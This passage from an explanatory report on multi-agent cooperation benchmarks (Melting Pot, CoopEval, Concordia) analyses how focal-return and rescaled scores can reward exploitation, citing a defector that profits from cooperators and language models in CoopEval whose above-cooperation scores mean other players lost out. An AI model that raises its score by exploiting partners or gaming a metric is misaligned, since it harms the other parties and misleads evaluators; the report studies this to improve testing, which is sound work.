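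For example, suppose a test pairs each policy with three fixed partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The last column gives each policy's return against a copy of itself, which the average excludes.

| Policy under test | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Average | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
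| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20.0 | 30 |

The defector scores highest in this test, although a population of defectors would score only a third as much as a population of either other policy. If the evaluator adds a grim-trigger partner, the averages become 22.0, 24.8 and 22.5, and the defector drops to last place. Neither set of partners is obviously the right one. An evaluator who knows how often the agents will meet each kind of partner can weight the results by those frequencies, but for a general benchmark the frequencies are unknown.

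### High scores at someone else's expense

The defector leads because it takes 50 points from the unconditional cooperator, which gets nothing. Melting Pot contains real cases of this. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colors. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. When the background player takes only coins of its own color, the focal player scores highest by taking coins of both colors.

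Free riding doesn't always hurt the other players. Agapiou and colleagues argue that the group in Clean Up is best off if the visitors eat the apples, because the altruistic background players rarely eat. The focal return rewards the visitors for free riding in both games, so it can't distinguish harmless free riding from exploitation.

Leibo and colleagues propose the background players' return as a secondary measure. In their experiments, background players usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, even though the prosocial agents scored lower. The sum of all players' returns would not work as a single measure for the whole suite, because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

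Contracts in CoopEval raise the same issue. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale where full cooperation is 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Contracts only move points between players, and no outcome in these games has a higher total than full cooperation. A score above 1 therefore means that other players received less than they would have under full cooperation.

### Averages and scales

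The focal return also does not measure how the focal players divide their gains. In one Melting Pot game, a few players can guard rooms full of apples and shut the others out. Agapiou and colleagues note that taking turns could produce as many apples with less inequality, but this would not raise the focal return.

Putting games with different rewards on one scale creates further problems. Melting Pot rescales each return as

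(return − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest usually come from a random player and an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. Suppose a random player earns −100, mutual defectors earn 0, and the best agent earns 25. The defectors then score 0.8, which looks like near-success. This happened in Coins, where random play did so badly that all the trained agents appeared strong. When Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

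The upper end of the scoring range can also be unreliable. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiters did no better than random play, probably because they faced the same dilemma among themselves and each learned selfishly. Agents that did only slightly better could therefore get high scores. In several cooking games, the random player beat every trained agent in one scenario because it stayed out of the way of competent background players.

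A score above 1 in the 2023 contest meant only that a team had beaten the best baseline, and Agapiou and colleagues had not tuned those baselines carefully. Concordia's theoretical limits do not depend on how well other agents played. But the maximum may be unreachable if the background players refuse to cooperate, so a low score can reflect their choices as well as the agent's.

### What a sound test would report

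For a shared driving policy, the test report should first give *V*(*x*, *x*) and state which labels and other inputs the cars receive. It should then give results for a range of mixes, from one car among strangers to a fleet with only a few strangers. For each mix, it should report the fleet's return and the strangers' return separately, in their original units, and list the worst scenarios beside the average. The strangers should include cooperators, defectors, reciprocators and agents from independent training runs, since each can reveal a different weakness.

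The comparison should also include simple rules such as "always defect". If such a rule beats the trained policies, the test rewards something other than cooperation. Evaluators should keep the final scenarios secret until designers can no longer change their agents, and repeat the whole training process with several random seeds.

None of the suites described here routinely tests whether an owner would gain by abandoning the shared policy. Evaluators can test this as Piche and colleagues did with their language models, by training a new agent *z* against the frozen policy *x* and comparing *V*(*z*, *x*) with *V*(*x*, *x*). If the new agent scores higher, the policy is vulnerable even if it did well in every scenario. Otherwise, the strength of the result depends on how well the new agent was trained, because a better-trained one might still gain.
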